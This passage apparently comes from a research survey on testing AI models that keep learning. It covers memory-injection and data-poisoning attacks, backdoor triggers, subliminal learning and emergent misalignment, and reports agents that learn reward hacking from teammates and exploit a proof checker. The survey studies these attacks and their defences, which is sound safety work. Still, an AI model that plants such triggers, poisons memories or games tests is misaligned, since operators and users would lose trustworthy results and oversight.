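The last column is the product of the two before it. Four of the systems stored nearly every instruction, so a tester who inspected only the stores would have rated A-MEM and Graphiti equal. But agents using A-MEM carried out the instruction almost three times as often as agents using Graphiti. Graphiti keeps a full record of each session but retrieves short statements about how things are related. In one banking run, the record contained the instruction word for word, but none of the retrieved statements included it.

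These figures are attack success rates with no baseline subtracted. Subtracting one would change them little, because an agent would rarely carry out an attacker's instruction by accident.

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MINJA, the best-known attack on written memories, in which the attacker can only send ordinary queries. These queries lead the agent to write misleading records into its memory, and the agent later uses those records when it answers someone else. The paper reports success rates of over 95% for getting the records into memory and, on most datasets, over 70% for changing the later answer.

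*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, published in January 2026, criticises these conditions as idealised because the memories held few honest records. In its experiments, an agent looks up hospital records, and the attack is meant to make it return another patient's data. With an empty memory, the attack changed the answer in 62% of cases with GPT-4o-mini and 52.94% with Llama-3.1-8B. When the memory already held six honest records, two of them about the targeted patient, the rates fell to 6.67% and 0%. The measured rate of injection into Llama's memory stayed at 99.95%, so measuring storage alone would have made the attack look almost perfect even though it changed no answers.

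The criticism rests on a narrow test of one pair of patients, one question and 50 wordings of the attack. The agent also searched its memory by counting how many single characters it would have to change to turn one text into another, which favoured honest records that mentioned only the targeted patient's number. Yang and colleagues' larger experiment still supports the criticism. When the memory first received a long harmless history, agents carried out the instruction in a smaller share of later tasks with every system. With Letta they never carried it out, but with Memora they did so at least once in 45% of runs.

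### Spread to unrelated topics

In 2025 Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not mention them. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers to selected questions unrelated to code about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*. It did not appear when the users in the examples had asked for flawed code for a security class, so the code alone was not enough to cause it. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues later reproduced the effect in open models with as few as 0.5 billion weights, using training data that included bad medical advice.

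Anthropic researchers reported a similar effect from *reward hacking*, in which a model earns its reward by cheating on the task. Models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to misbehave elsewhere. Outsiders could not check how general this was because they had neither Claude's weights nor the details of its training. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes a reproduction with open models, training tasks and algorithms. It found some emergent misalignment, which makes the effect less likely to be peculiar to one company's training.

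Unwanted behaviour can also spread within a single conversation. In *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) studied models that take up to ten training steps just before they answer and then return to their original weights. They tried each of 50 harmful requests ten times and counted the requests that produced at least one harmful reply. Without this training, the average across models was 4%. It rose to 17% when an adapter trained only on the text of the request, and to 93% when the adapter trained on the beginning of a compliant reply to that request. It was 95% when the adapter trained on the beginnings of compliant replies to five other harmful requests, so the models had learned to comply with harmful requests in general.

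Feng and colleagues, by contrast, found that training on an attacker's messages raised compliance with the targeted request but hardly changed compliance with other requests. This is probably because their system never trained on the model's replies, whereas Antonelli and colleagues' adapters trained on replies in which the model agreed. Testers can expect the effect to spread further when a learner trains on model replies, so they should give such a learner more probes on unrelated topics.

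Harmless data can spread unwanted behaviour too. *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Khattar, Rashid and colleagues, 2026) studied a learner that gets no outside feedback. The learner samples 64 answers to each question, treats the most common one as correct and rewards replies that match it. The researchers trained five models, with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, on competition mathematics and mixed in six harmful requests for every ten problems.

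These attacks reduced compliance with harmful requests in 13 of 15 combinations of model and attack set, left it unchanged in one and increased it in one. Qwen2.5-0.5B's compliance rate on one set fell from 27% to 5%. The one increase was on a set where Qwen2.5-1.5B already complied 82% of the time, and its rate rose to 94%. Majority voting strengthens whatever a model already does most often. It strengthened refusals more than harmful answers because the program treated the end of each reply as the answer, and most refusals end in the same few words.

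When Khattar and colleagues mixed in 50 ordinary instructions instead of harmful requests, compliance with harmful requests rose in all five models, by 2 to 16 percentage points. The researchers think training rewarded the models for following instructions, which made them more likely to follow any instruction. Performance on the intended task also fell. Llama-3.2-3B solved 31.5% of the mathematics problems after training on mathematics alone, but only 16.9% with the ordinary instructions added. The most damaging messages joined a harmful request to a mathematics problem, and raised Llama-3-8B's compliance on a separate set of harmful requests from about 1% to 45%.

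Testers need a run with only harmless data to see whether harmful requests have reduced a model's safety improvement. In this study, Llama-3.2-3B complied with 35% of requests in one attack set before training, 16% after training on a mixture of mathematics and similar requests, and 5% after training on mathematics alone. The harmful requests may therefore have reduced the improvement by 11 points, although a single result like this could be chance. If a tester compared the mixture-trained model with only the original, the harmful requests would misleadingly seem to have made it safer.

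Unwanted content can spread through data that never mentions it. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls, had it write lists of numbers, and fine-tuned a copy of the original model on those numbers. The copy then named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%. They called this *subliminal learning*. A recall probe would find nothing, because no training item mentions owls.

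Subliminal learning generally failed when the model generating the data and the learner did not share the same starting model. Simon Schrodi and colleagues later found that paraphrasing the prompts usually suppressed it. An outside attacker would therefore need a model closely related to the learner. The effect is more relevant when a learner trains on text written by other copies of itself, because one corrupted copy could affect the rest through harmless-looking data.

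### Cheating learned from teammates

Agents that share a record of their work can pick up habits from one another without any change to their weights. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems that each had one faulty test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. A cheating agent wrote code to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

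Agents working alone cheated in 7% of cases. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 that shared a file listing each teammate's earlier code and whether it had been accepted. In the first round, 33% of these agents cheated (133 of 408), even though the file was still empty and they had no one to imitate. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When lone agents received that sentence and an empty file, 44% cheated (30 of 68). Someone who only compared teams with the original lone agents would have attributed an effect of the instructions to the teammates.

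Teammates influenced agents once there was a cheat to copy. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Marking the cheat as rejected did little to prevent this, and the agents also cheated on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Cheating can also spread quickly through a shared record. tbreak reports on a September 2026 case study in which Google DeepMind researchers had 100 agents work on 71 mathematical conjectures. One agent found a flaw in the proof checker, and fake solutions then spread through a shared library to all the remaining open problems in 27 minutes. Some agents warned the others and filed complaints without human prompting. When agents share state, testers should therefore record how many adopt the unwanted behaviour and how quickly, as well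 as its final rate.

### Effects that need a trigger or a delay

Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *PoisonBench*, tested 22 models on poisoned preference data. Such data consists of pairs of replies to the same prompt, with a label for the better one, and developers use it to train assistants to give replies that people prefer. In 3% of the pairs, the researchers rewrote the preferred reply so that it mentioned a chosen subject, such as Tesla, and added a trigger sentence to the prompt. They scored each model with two formulas:

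attack success = mentions with the trigger − mentions by a clean model

stealth = 1 − |mentions without the trigger − mentions by a clean model|.

The clean model went through the same training on unaltered data. Attack success is therefore similar to incorporation, except that its baseline is a run on harmless data instead of a frozen run.

Attack success, averaged over four planted subjects, ranged from 0.7 points for Yi-1.5-9B to 81.9 for Qwen-1.5-14B. Stealth was above 97% in 21 of the 22 models, so probes without the trigger would have found almost nothing, even in the most vulnerable model. Larger models were not reliably safer. In the Qwen-2.5 family, attack success was 8 points for the smallest model, 78 for the 14-billion-parameter model and 54 for the 32-billion-parameter model.

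The results also varied within a single model. Llama-3.1-8B's score was 47 points for one planted subject and less than 1 for another. For a single subject, Llama-3-8B scored 5.6 with one trigger and 96.6 with another. Testing only one planted claim and one trigger could have made either model look nearly immune or highly vulnerable.

Triggers can also work in forms that the data never contained. In another experiment, Fu and colleagues swapped the labels on some pairs so that the models learned to prefer less helpful replies. They swapped labels where the prompt gave the current year as 2024 or 2025, and kept the correct labels where it gave 2022 or 2023. Llama-3-8B's helpfulness score was 63 for the clean years and 27 for the poisoned ones. It scored 28 for 2026 and 32 for 2027, although neither year had appeared in training. A learner poisoned this way could therefore pass every test run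 in one year and still give less helpful replies the next year.

Other triggers are narrower. Souly and colleagues trained models to switch from English to German after a trigger, but the models mostly continued in English when tested with similar-looking phrases. Probes therefore need to include the trigger, variations of it and plain wording.

Evaluations need to probe for unwanted content repeatedly because its effects can be delayed. Yang and colleagues compared how often agents carried out a planted instruction in the session where they first read it with how often they did so in later tasks. The immediate rate was higher for all five memory systems with the original wording, but the later rate was higher for all five after another model refined the wording to suit each system. With A-MEM, agents followed the refined instruction in 19% of first sessions and 44% of later tasks, so a safety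 check right after the agent read the document would have measured less than half the later rate.

Over sequences of up to 60 tasks, the effect faded for four of the systems but stayed at about 15% for Letta, which keeps some notes permanently in the context. Agents can also copy a planted instruction into new memories, for example by following it and then recording what they did. With the refined wording, 13% of A-MEM's retrievals of the instruction came only from later copies, and another 50% included both the original and a copy.

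Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary and a colleague at the University of Regina studied 2,614 simulated attack sequences against agents with memory. They write in Stuff that attacks that waited for a trigger or shifted behaviour gradually could pass checks of individual steps until their effects appeared in later interactions. Some attacks looked more worrying at one stage and less so at the next before they succeeded. The account gives no success rates, so it is better evidence for the need to test whole sequences than for how common such attacks are.

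Changes to weights can also fade at different speeds. Souly and colleagues trained three models whose language switch worked almost every time on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps each. The switch weakened in all three, but in one model it weakened faster at first than in another and later ended up stronger. In the library example, a tester could repeat the Tuesday question right after the last planted message and again 100, 500 and 1,000 items later.

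### Judges and rubrics

Some responses need no judge. A program can check whether the assistant set the reminder for 4:30, or which patient's record an agent opened. For free text, the tester needs people or a model to apply a rubric written before the run. A rubric for the Tuesday question could have these categories:

- The reply gives eight, or mentions five only to correct it.
- The reply says that some residents think the library closes at five.
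- The reply gives both times, or does not commit to either.
- The reply gives five as the closing time.
- The reply is meaningless.

A reply counts as an assertion only if it gives five as the closing time. The judge should see replies from the online and frozen runs in random order, without knowing which run produced each one.

All judges make mistakes, but subtracting the frozen run removes some of their effect. Let p be the true rate of unwanted replies, f the share of acceptable replies that the judge wrongly marks as unwanted, and m the share of unwanted replies that it misses. The judge then reports a rate of f + (1 − f − m)p. If f and m are the same in both runs, subtraction gives

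measured incorporation = (1 − f − m) × true incorporation.

With both error rates at 10%, a true incorporation of 10 points is measured as 8. The false alarms cancel out, but the remaining error shrinks the measured effect.

This holds only if the judge makes the same errors in both runs, and training can cause new ones. Antonelli and colleagues found that a model trained on a single request sometimes produced the opening words of a compliant reply followed by gibberish or repetition. They collected 50 such outputs, and their judge, Llama 3 70B, marked all of them as harmful, although none were. Adding these outputs to 300 replies that people had labelled reduced the judge's accuracy from 91% to 78%. Models without this training rarely produce such text, so subtracting the frozen run would leave nearly all of this error in the result.

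The researchers solved the problem by adding a second judge that checks whether a reply is meaningful. This judge rejected all 50 outputs and brought accuracy to 92.3%. An earlier version also rejected meaningful replies that the benchmark had cut off at 150 tokens, which raised the number of harmful replies missed from 6 to 26. A new check on a judge therefore needs its own comparison with human labels. The labelled sample should include replies from both runs and from every level.

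In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) tested three ways of detecting when a model cheats on programming tasks, using a model judge, hidden tests and a program that detects edits to the test files, and checked them against human review. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and the hidden tests added little. Human effort is therefore best spent on ambiguous replies. A judge from a different model family than the learner is also safer. Yang and colleagues used GPT-5.6-Luna as both their main agent and their judge, which could hide errors that the two roles share.

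### One answer or the best of ten

Antonelli and colleagues trained models through a commercial fine-tuning service and reported both the average rate of harmful replies and the best-of-ten rate, which is the share of requests that produced at least one harmful reply in ten. After five training steps on examples of compliance, Qwen3-8B gave a harmful reply 17.8% of the time. If every request had the same 17.8% chance, the best-of-ten rate would be about 86%. It was 56%, so the harmful replies were concentrated on some of the requests, which the average alone would not show.

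The best-of-ten rate, which is the chance that at least one of ten replies is unwanted, is a poor measure of how much unwanted content a model has absorbed when both runs being compared have high rates. If learning doubles the chance of an unwanted reply from 30% to 60%, the best-of-ten rate rises only from 97% to nearly 100%. The average rate across replies is therefore the better main measure.

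### Incorporation as exposure grows

To find how many exposures a learner needs before it absorbs a false claim, a tester can probe snapshots after 0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 planted messages about the library, comparing each with the frozen copy at the same point. One learner might repeat the false closing time after a single message and another only after 20, and a single measurement at the end of the stream would not show this difference.

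Fu and colleagues varied the hostile share of their preference data from 0.01% to 5% and fitted curves to the results. For Llama-3-8B and Tesla, with f as the frequency of mentions and r as the hostile share, the fit was

ln f = 143.37r − 7.41.

This gives a frequency of about 0.3% when 1% of the data is hostile, 4.5% at 3% and 79% at 5%. Fu and colleagues' curve is almost flat up to 1% and very steep above 3%, so a tester who stopped at 1% would have concluded that the model was safe. In this case, the curve seems to contradict their conclusion that even a minimal amount of poisoned data can substantially change a model.

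Because the dataset had a fixed size, the number of hostile examples rose with their share, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. Souly and colleagues separated them. They trained models of different sizes from scratch, and they also continued training a half-trained model with 6.9 billion weights, varying the hostile share between 0.1% and 5%. The success of the language switch depended mainly on the number of hostile examples the model had seen, rather than their share. An exposure curve for a learner that updates its weights should therefore have the count on its horizontal axis, with the share stated alongside.

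The finding may not apply to every kind of unwanted content. In a backdoor attack, the clean data does not contain the trigger, so adding more of it does little to contradict the planted behaviour. True messages about the library do contradict a false closing time, so the ratio of true to false messages could matter much more in that case. Testers can check this by keeping the number of planted messages fixed and varying the number of true ones.

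Competition between planted and honest notes clearly matters in written memories, where only a few notes at a time reach the context. In the hospital experiment, most attacks failed against six honest records, and doubling the attack messages from two to four made no significant difference. For a memory-based learner, the tester should report the number of both planted and honest notes on the same subject.

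More training on hostile data does not always produce more unwanted behaviour. Antonelli and colleagues trained adapters on five examples of compliance, then tested them on harmful requests that were not in those examples. The table shows the share of these requests that produced at least one harmful reply in ten.

| Model | No training | 1 step | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
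| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 84% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2% | 0% | 8% | 78% | 60% |
| Llama 3 70B | 4% | 10% | 28% | 94% | 86% |

The two larger models look resistant after one step but not after five, and their rates of unsafe responses then fall between five and ten steps. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B through the commercial service, its rate fell from 56% after five steps to 2% after ten, possibly because the overtrained model produced nonsense, which the researchers counted as safe. A tester who measured only after ten steps would have missed the much higher rate at five.

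## Measuring how well the model can be steered away

Once a learner has absorbed unwanted content, the people responsible for it need to know how much of that content they can remove. Steerability expresses this as a share:

steerability = 1 − (incorporation after correction / incorporation before correction).

Suppose a learner asserts 16 of 40 planted claims after the stream, and the frozen copy asserts 4. Incorporation is 40% − 10% = 30 percentage points. The operator then adds a corrective instruction, and the learner asserts 6. Incorporation falls to 5 points, so steerability is 1 − 5/30, or 83%.

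The ratio is unstable when the learner absorbed little. If the learner had asserted 5 claims before the correction, incorporation would have been a single claim, and one changed answer would move steerability from 0% to 100%. A tester can set a minimum for incorporation in advance, such as 10 points, and report only the raw rates when incorporation falls below it.

Steerability can exceed 100%, because a correction may remove unwanted responses that the model gave before the stream. If the corrected learner asserts 2 claims, fewer than the frozen copy's 4, incorporation is −5 points and steerability is 117%. If the frozen copy also drops to 2 claims when given the same correction, the correction removed everything the stream had added and half of what was there before. Negative steerability means that the correction increased unwanted responses, for instance by repeating the false claim.

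The raw rates have to appear beside the ratio because very different learners can have the same steerability. With a frozen rate of 10%, a learner whose rate of unwanted responses falls from 90% to 50% and one whose rate falls from 14% to 12% both have a steerability of 50%.

### Who can steer the learner, and when

The *developer* trains the underlying model, and the *operator* runs the service that people use. They may be the same company. Each one's options depend on its access to the weights, the training process and the stored memories.

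| Moment | Method | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the stream | Training the model to resist attacks | The developer, or an operator who can fine-tune the model |
| During the stream | Filtering what the learner learns from | The operator |
| During the stream | Limiting updates, or steering the model's internal activity | Whoever runs the training and has the weights |
| After the stream | Instructions | A user for their own conversations, the operator for everyone's |
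| After the stream | Corrective messages | Anyone whose messages reach the learner |
| After the stream | Unlearning | Whoever has the weights and a record of the training items |
| After the stream | Return to an earlier state | The operator; users can often delete their own saved memories |

Filters include the removal of suspicious users in SafetyMix and the input screening that Feng and colleagues tried alongside their perplexity detector.

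When a method is applied before or during the stream, there is no uncorrected model to compare with. The tester therefore runs the stream twice, once with the method and once without, and uses the incorporation measured in the run without it as the "before" figure.

### A procedure for testing a correction

The tester saves a snapshot of the learner at the end of the stream and makes one copy for each correction method. The tester sets a limit for each method in advance, such as one instruction of 100 words, ten corrective messages, or 200 flagged items for unlearning. Without a limit, a tester could keep correcting until the score looked good, and the result would depend mostly on how long the tester persisted.

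The tester then probes the learner with wordings that appear in neither the stream nor the correction. Some probes should imitate the style of the hostile items, because a correction can suppress a behaviour in ordinary conversation but not elsewhere. If the correction is an instruction, the tester should also remove it and probe again, to learn whether it changed the learner's state or only suppressed the behaviour while it was present.

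The tester then measures lost utility by checking the learner's performance on ordinary tasks, its recall of true facts from the stream, and its willingness to answer harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. For example, an instruction to say nothing about the library would remove the true closing time along with every false one.

Finally, learning resumes in two copies of the corrected model. One receives only harmless items, and the other receives a stream with the original share of hostile ones. If incorporation in the first copy goes from 30 points to 5 after correction and back to 15 after 500 harmless items, steerability has fallen from 83% to 50% without a new attack. In the second copy, some of the rise may be new learning. To estimate how much, the same continuation can be given to a copy that was not trained on the first stream.

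### Training against attacks before the stream

In *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained an attacking model and a defending model against each other. The attacker began with strategies that GPT-4o had extracted from ten research papers. It analysed its failures, proposed new attacks and trained on those that worked. The defender then trained to refuse the successful attacks, and the cycle repeated.

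The researchers tested each version on 100 harmful goals not used in training, with eight attempts per goal. The trained attacker succeeded at least once on 73% of the goals against the original defender, and on 4% after the defender's first round of training. Further training raised the attacker's rate to 9%, and the defender's second round lowered it to 7%.

The defender developed resistance more slowly to an attack from outside this contest. One published method succeeded every time against the original defender, 96% of the time after the first round, and 38% after the second. Testing only against the attacker used in training would have made the first round look like a near-complete solution.

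The defender's average score on a set of ordinary tasks hardly changed (56.2% before and 56.3% after), but its mathematics score fell from 75.4% to 68.5% and its instruction-following score from 60.1% to 54.1%. A large gain in programming, from 28.7% to 42.7%, offset these losses. Evaluators therefore need to report utility separately for each task.

Despite the word "lifelong", the experiment covered only two rounds, and the defender did not learn from users between them. Whether this kind of resistance survives further learning is a separate question, and there is good evidence that ordinary safety training often does not survive it.

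### Limiting what each update can change

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, treat the loss of safety training as catastrophic forgetting. They first trained LLaMA2-7B to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned an adapter on a customer's data, as a commercial fine-tuning service would. The customer's task was solving mathematics problems, classifying film reviews or writing code. In the main poisoned runs, 10% of the customer's examples were harmful requests with harmful answers.

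The table gives the ASR, averaged over three sets of harmful requests. The last two columns come from the mathematics run, and a dash marks a figure the researchers did not report.

| Method | ASR, mathematics | ASR, reviews | ASR, code | Problems solved | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 76.7% | 78.3% | 86.9% | 22.4% | 1.3% |
| SafeInstr | 5.8% | 6.4% | 7.2% | 21.4% | – |
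| Lisa | 1.8% | 6.6% | 1.2% | 20.0% | 18.0% |
| SafeLoRA | 24.4% | 72.4% | 35.5% | 23.0% | – |
| DER | 2.3% | 5.9% | 1.7% | 20.8% | 14.4% |
| A-GEM | 16.6% | 15.0% | 6.8% | 20.6% | – |
| LwF | 2.7% | 2.1% | 4.3% | 20.4% | 3.0% |

The first three defences come from earlier work on safe fine-tuning, and Alssum and colleagues adapted the other three from research on forgetting. DER, which they recommend, stores a few hundred safety examples together with the scores that the safe model gave to each possible next token. Training then minimises

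error on the customer's examples + λ × (change in scores on the stored examples)²,

where λ sets how strongly the method resists change. A-GEM also stores safety examples, but uses them to remove the part of an update that would increase the error on them. LwF stores none. It keeps the model's internal representation of the customer's own examples close to what it was before.

DER was the most robust method as the share of poisoned data increased. With 30% of the mathematics data poisoned, its ASR was 4.8%, compared with 7.1% for Lisa and 59.9% for LwF, which had already failed at 20%. LwF's ASR at 10% is identical, to the decimal, to its ASR on clean data for all three tasks. This may be a copying error, so the 10% results should be checked. DER's main drawback is over-refusal. After the mathematics run, it refused 14.4% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, about eleven times the rate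 after ordinary fine-tuning.

Much of the damage in the mathematics run came from ordinary fine-tuning. Training on clean mathematics data gave an ASR of 66.0%, and the poisoned examples added 10.7 points. On film reviews, the clean run gave 6.2% and the poisoned examples added 72.1 points.

The steerability formula can give misleading results. When the baseline is ordinary clean fine-tuning instead of a frozen run, DER's steerability is about 100% on film reviews and 695% on mathematics. The second figure is so large because the numerator also includes the harm from clean data that DER prevented, while the denominator includes only the small effect of the poison. Comparing DER's poisoned run with its own clean run gives 93% and 83%, which are more sensible measures of how well it resisted the poison.

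### Harm that harmless learning sets off

A learner can also start from a model that someone has tampered with. In *dormant poisoning*, an attacker alters a model before release so that it behaves safely until someone fine-tunes it, even on harmless data. Lee, Patil and colleagues studied such models in *Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents* (October 2026). A poisoned Qwen3-4B complied with none of the harmful requests in a standard test at release, but with 61.5% of them after fine-tuning on school mathematics. When the same model worked as an agent with tools, harmless fine-tuning raised its average rate of harmful actions from 14.0% to 93.9%.

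For such a model, comparing only an online run with a frozen run would be misleading. The frozen copy would look safe and the online copy dangerous, even though the stream had taught the model nothing harmful. A run on an entirely harmless stream would reveal the problem, because it would show the same rise.

Lee and colleagues' defence, LookAhead, tries each planned update on a temporary copy of the model. Before training, it collects 50 harmful requests, the released model's safe response to each, and a harmless version of each request. If an update makes the safe response less likely for the harmful request, or more likely for the harmless version, LookAhead adds a penalty. The second check is meant to prevent over-refusal. Without it, the model refused 25.6% of harmless prompts, compared with 2.0% for the full method.

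The researchers also fine-tuned the poisoned model on three harmless tasks in succession, with each defence active throughout.

| Defence | ASR after mathematics | ASR after medical questions | ASR after code | Harmless prompts refused at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5% | 64.5% | 73.0% | 0.4% |
| SafeDelta | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 16.4% |
| Safety-mix | 0.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 23.2% |
| Lisa | 4.5% | 1.5% | 23.0% | 8.8% |
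| LookAhead | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% | 3.6% |

Lisa appeared to work after two tasks but failed on the third, so a test that stopped after two would have missed its weakness. SafeDelta and Safety-mix kept the harmful behaviour low, but models using them refused many more harmless prompts than models using LookAhead. Because every defence stayed on, the experiment does not show whether the harmful behaviour would return if an operator switched the defence off.

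### Steering the model's internal activity

Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced *persona vectors* in 2025. While a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. To find the vector for a trait such as flattery, researchers collect answers that show the trait and answers that show its opposite, average the activations for each group, and subtract:

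v = average activation with the trait − average activation without it.

An operator with access to the weights can suppress the trait by subtracting a multiple of v while the model answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also lists monitoring as a use of these vectors.

*Preventative steering* does the reverse during training. It adds v while the model learns from data that shows the trait, then removes v before the model is used. Because v already supplies the trait, there is less training pressure to build it into the weights.

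In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-7B with data in which the assistant gives malicious advice. A judge model scored malice from 0 to 100. After training on moderately malicious data, Qwen scored 34.3 with ordinary training and 1.3 with preventative steering. After training on strongly malicious data, it scored 91.7 with ordinary training and 33.3 with preventative steering.

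To test whether steering also blocked harmless learning, the researchers rewrote every training answer in capital letters, a habit that a selective defence should let the model learn. The undefended model used capitals 99.4% of the time and the steered model 50.8%. Stronger steering blocked nearly all the malicious behaviour but also the capitals. A model that keeps learning would likewise miss legitimate lessons in the same messages that carry the unwanted content.

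Preventative steering can also change behaviour unintentionally. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) trained three models on data that encouraged invented facts or flattery. At the strongest steering setting, the trait scores still ranged from 28% to 95%, down from 89% to 100% without steering. Steering against invented facts had a much larger effect on refusals. In Qwen2.5-7B, compliance with harmful requests fell from 72.3% to 4.4%, while the score for invented facts was still 77.3%.

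That side effect was welcome, but steering Llama-3.1-8B against flattery raised its compliance on the same test from 8.2% to 11.9%. General knowledge and coherence hardly changed in these runs, so tests of capability alone would have missed both effects. Each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller change is doubtful.

Subtracting the vector at the time of use suppressed the traits more completely, to below 6% in every model. But Tang and colleagues applied this method to the original models, which had not trained on the unwanted data, so it is unclear from their results how well it would remove a trait that a learner had already acquired.

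### Inoculation prompting and its triggers

*Inoculation prompting* needs no access to activations. Whoever runs the training adds an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leaves it out when people use the model. Because the instruction already prompts the behaviour during training, the model is less likely to learn to behave that way without it. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and in capitals. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training examples, the model answered in English once the instruction was removed, still often in capitals.

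The method also almost eliminated emergent misalignment in three experiments, and it protected a model from a backdoor when the instruction mentioned only "an unusual token" and not the trigger itself. A provider can therefore use the method without knowing exactly which items are poisoned, but has to guess what kind of behaviour the model would learn from them.

Grant and colleagues compared inoculation with preventative steering at settings that let through about the same amount of capitalisation. The two prevented malice about equally well in a fresh model. When a model that was already strongly malicious was trained further, steering left malice 61 points lower than training without a defence did, while inoculation made a difference of less than one point. Inoculation was stronger with one fixed instruction than with three alternating ones, but it still removed far less of an established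 trait than steering did.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) later reported a more serious weakness in inoculation. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on ordinary data mixed with a small set of answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography. Asked its name in the format of those answers, the model said it was Hitler 31% of the time. Inoculation suppressed this in nine of ten training runs. But when the researchers put the inoculation instruction back, the rate was close to 100%. The opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, also brought the persona back at substantial rates.

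Diluting bad data can hide its effects in the same way. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of standard questions, but to 22.3% when a system instruction asked for answers in a code template. Corrective training worked better. A model trained first on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 good conversations gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the template, still about ten times its rate without it.

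A tester who knows only the standard questions would score these models as almost fully corrected. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts revived the behaviour more strongly when they produced activations close to those of the inoculation instruction, and that this similarity predicted the effect better than similarity of wording did. A tester with access to the weights could therefore compare activations to find new wordings that are more likely to revive the behaviour. The tester should also repeat the training, since *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found that the effect of negated prompts and synonyms varied widely between runs.

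### Correcting the learner afterwards

An instruction is the easiest correction to apply, but it may be too weak to undo training. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained Gemma 2B on arithmetic problems in which the user always proposed the right answer and the model praised the user and agreed. The model then agreed with wrong answers too. Of seven instructions warning it that the user might be wrong, even the best reduced this only slightly. Most of the instructions the researchers added during training, which told the model that the user was correct, worked better. Small changes in wording mattered, though. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" was much more effective than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

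*Unlearning* changes a model's weights to remove the influence of particular training items. In work on privacy, the standard for comparison is a model retrained without those items. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) shows that this standard fails for poisoned data, because developers rarely find all the poison and the retrained model learns the same effect from what they missed. In experiments with image classifiers where attackers had altered 1% of the training data, retraining did not remove the effect even when the developer had found 80% of the altered items.

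The same could happen with language models. If an attacker planted 2,000 documents and the developer found 80% of them, 400 would remain, and 250 were enough to create a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

One method, Selective Synaptic Dampening, weakens the weights that matter most to the identified items. It removed a backdoor when Goel and colleagues identified only 10% of the poisoned images, but it reduced overall accuracy and failed completely when the attacker had swapped the labels of two classes. In *Potion*, Schoepf and Foster (2024) later reduced the average accuracy loss from 5.68 to 1.41 percentage points. In *MUBox* (2025), several other methods repaired swapped labels but left backdoors working. An evaluation should therefore test a correction separately against each type of attack.

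An operator who has found one bad answer but none of its causes could start by tracing it to the training data. *Delta-Influence* (2024) describes a method that can identify the training items responsible for a single affected test example, and then retrains the model without them. This is only possible if the operator has kept the streamed data.

*RESTOR* (2024) is a useful template for language models. It trains a clean model on documents with false facts, applies unlearning, and compares the clean, corrupted and unlearned versions on the same questions. This shows whether the unlearned model has only lost the false fact or has also recovered the true one. If a steerability measure checks only that the false fact is gone, an assistant that says it doesn't know when the library closes gets full marks, even though residents still can't get the closing time from it.

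Removal is also often superficial. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning in language models, reports that supposedly forgotten material can return under adversarial prompts or after harmless fine-tuning. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes such returns largely to syntax, so the harmless stream used after a correction should include sentences structured like the hostile ones but about other subjects.

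Returning to an earlier snapshot avoids this problem if the snapshot predates the attack. Suppose a tester saves the state every 100 items, the attack begins at item 450 and the operator notices it at item 600. Restoring the state from item 400 removes everything the model learned from the attack, but also everything it learned from the legitimate items among the last 200. The operator can replay those 200 items without the suspicious ones, but the model will relearn any hostile items the operator misses. If the model keeps written memories, deleting the original note may leave later copies in place.

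### Easy to correct, easy to corrupt

A learner that accepts every correction will accept false ones too. Many attacks look like corrections. For example, an attacker might claim that the library now closes at five instead of eight. Training a model on users who are always right, as in Wichers and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, makes it more likely to accept false corrections.

Giving the operator a separate channel avoids part of the conflict. If only the operator can write the system's instructions, a learner can follow a correction that arrives there and still doubt the same sentence from a user. But an operator cannot correct every fact that changes in a town, and a learner that ignored residents would miss most of those changes. The difficult case is therefore a channel that carries both true and false corrections.

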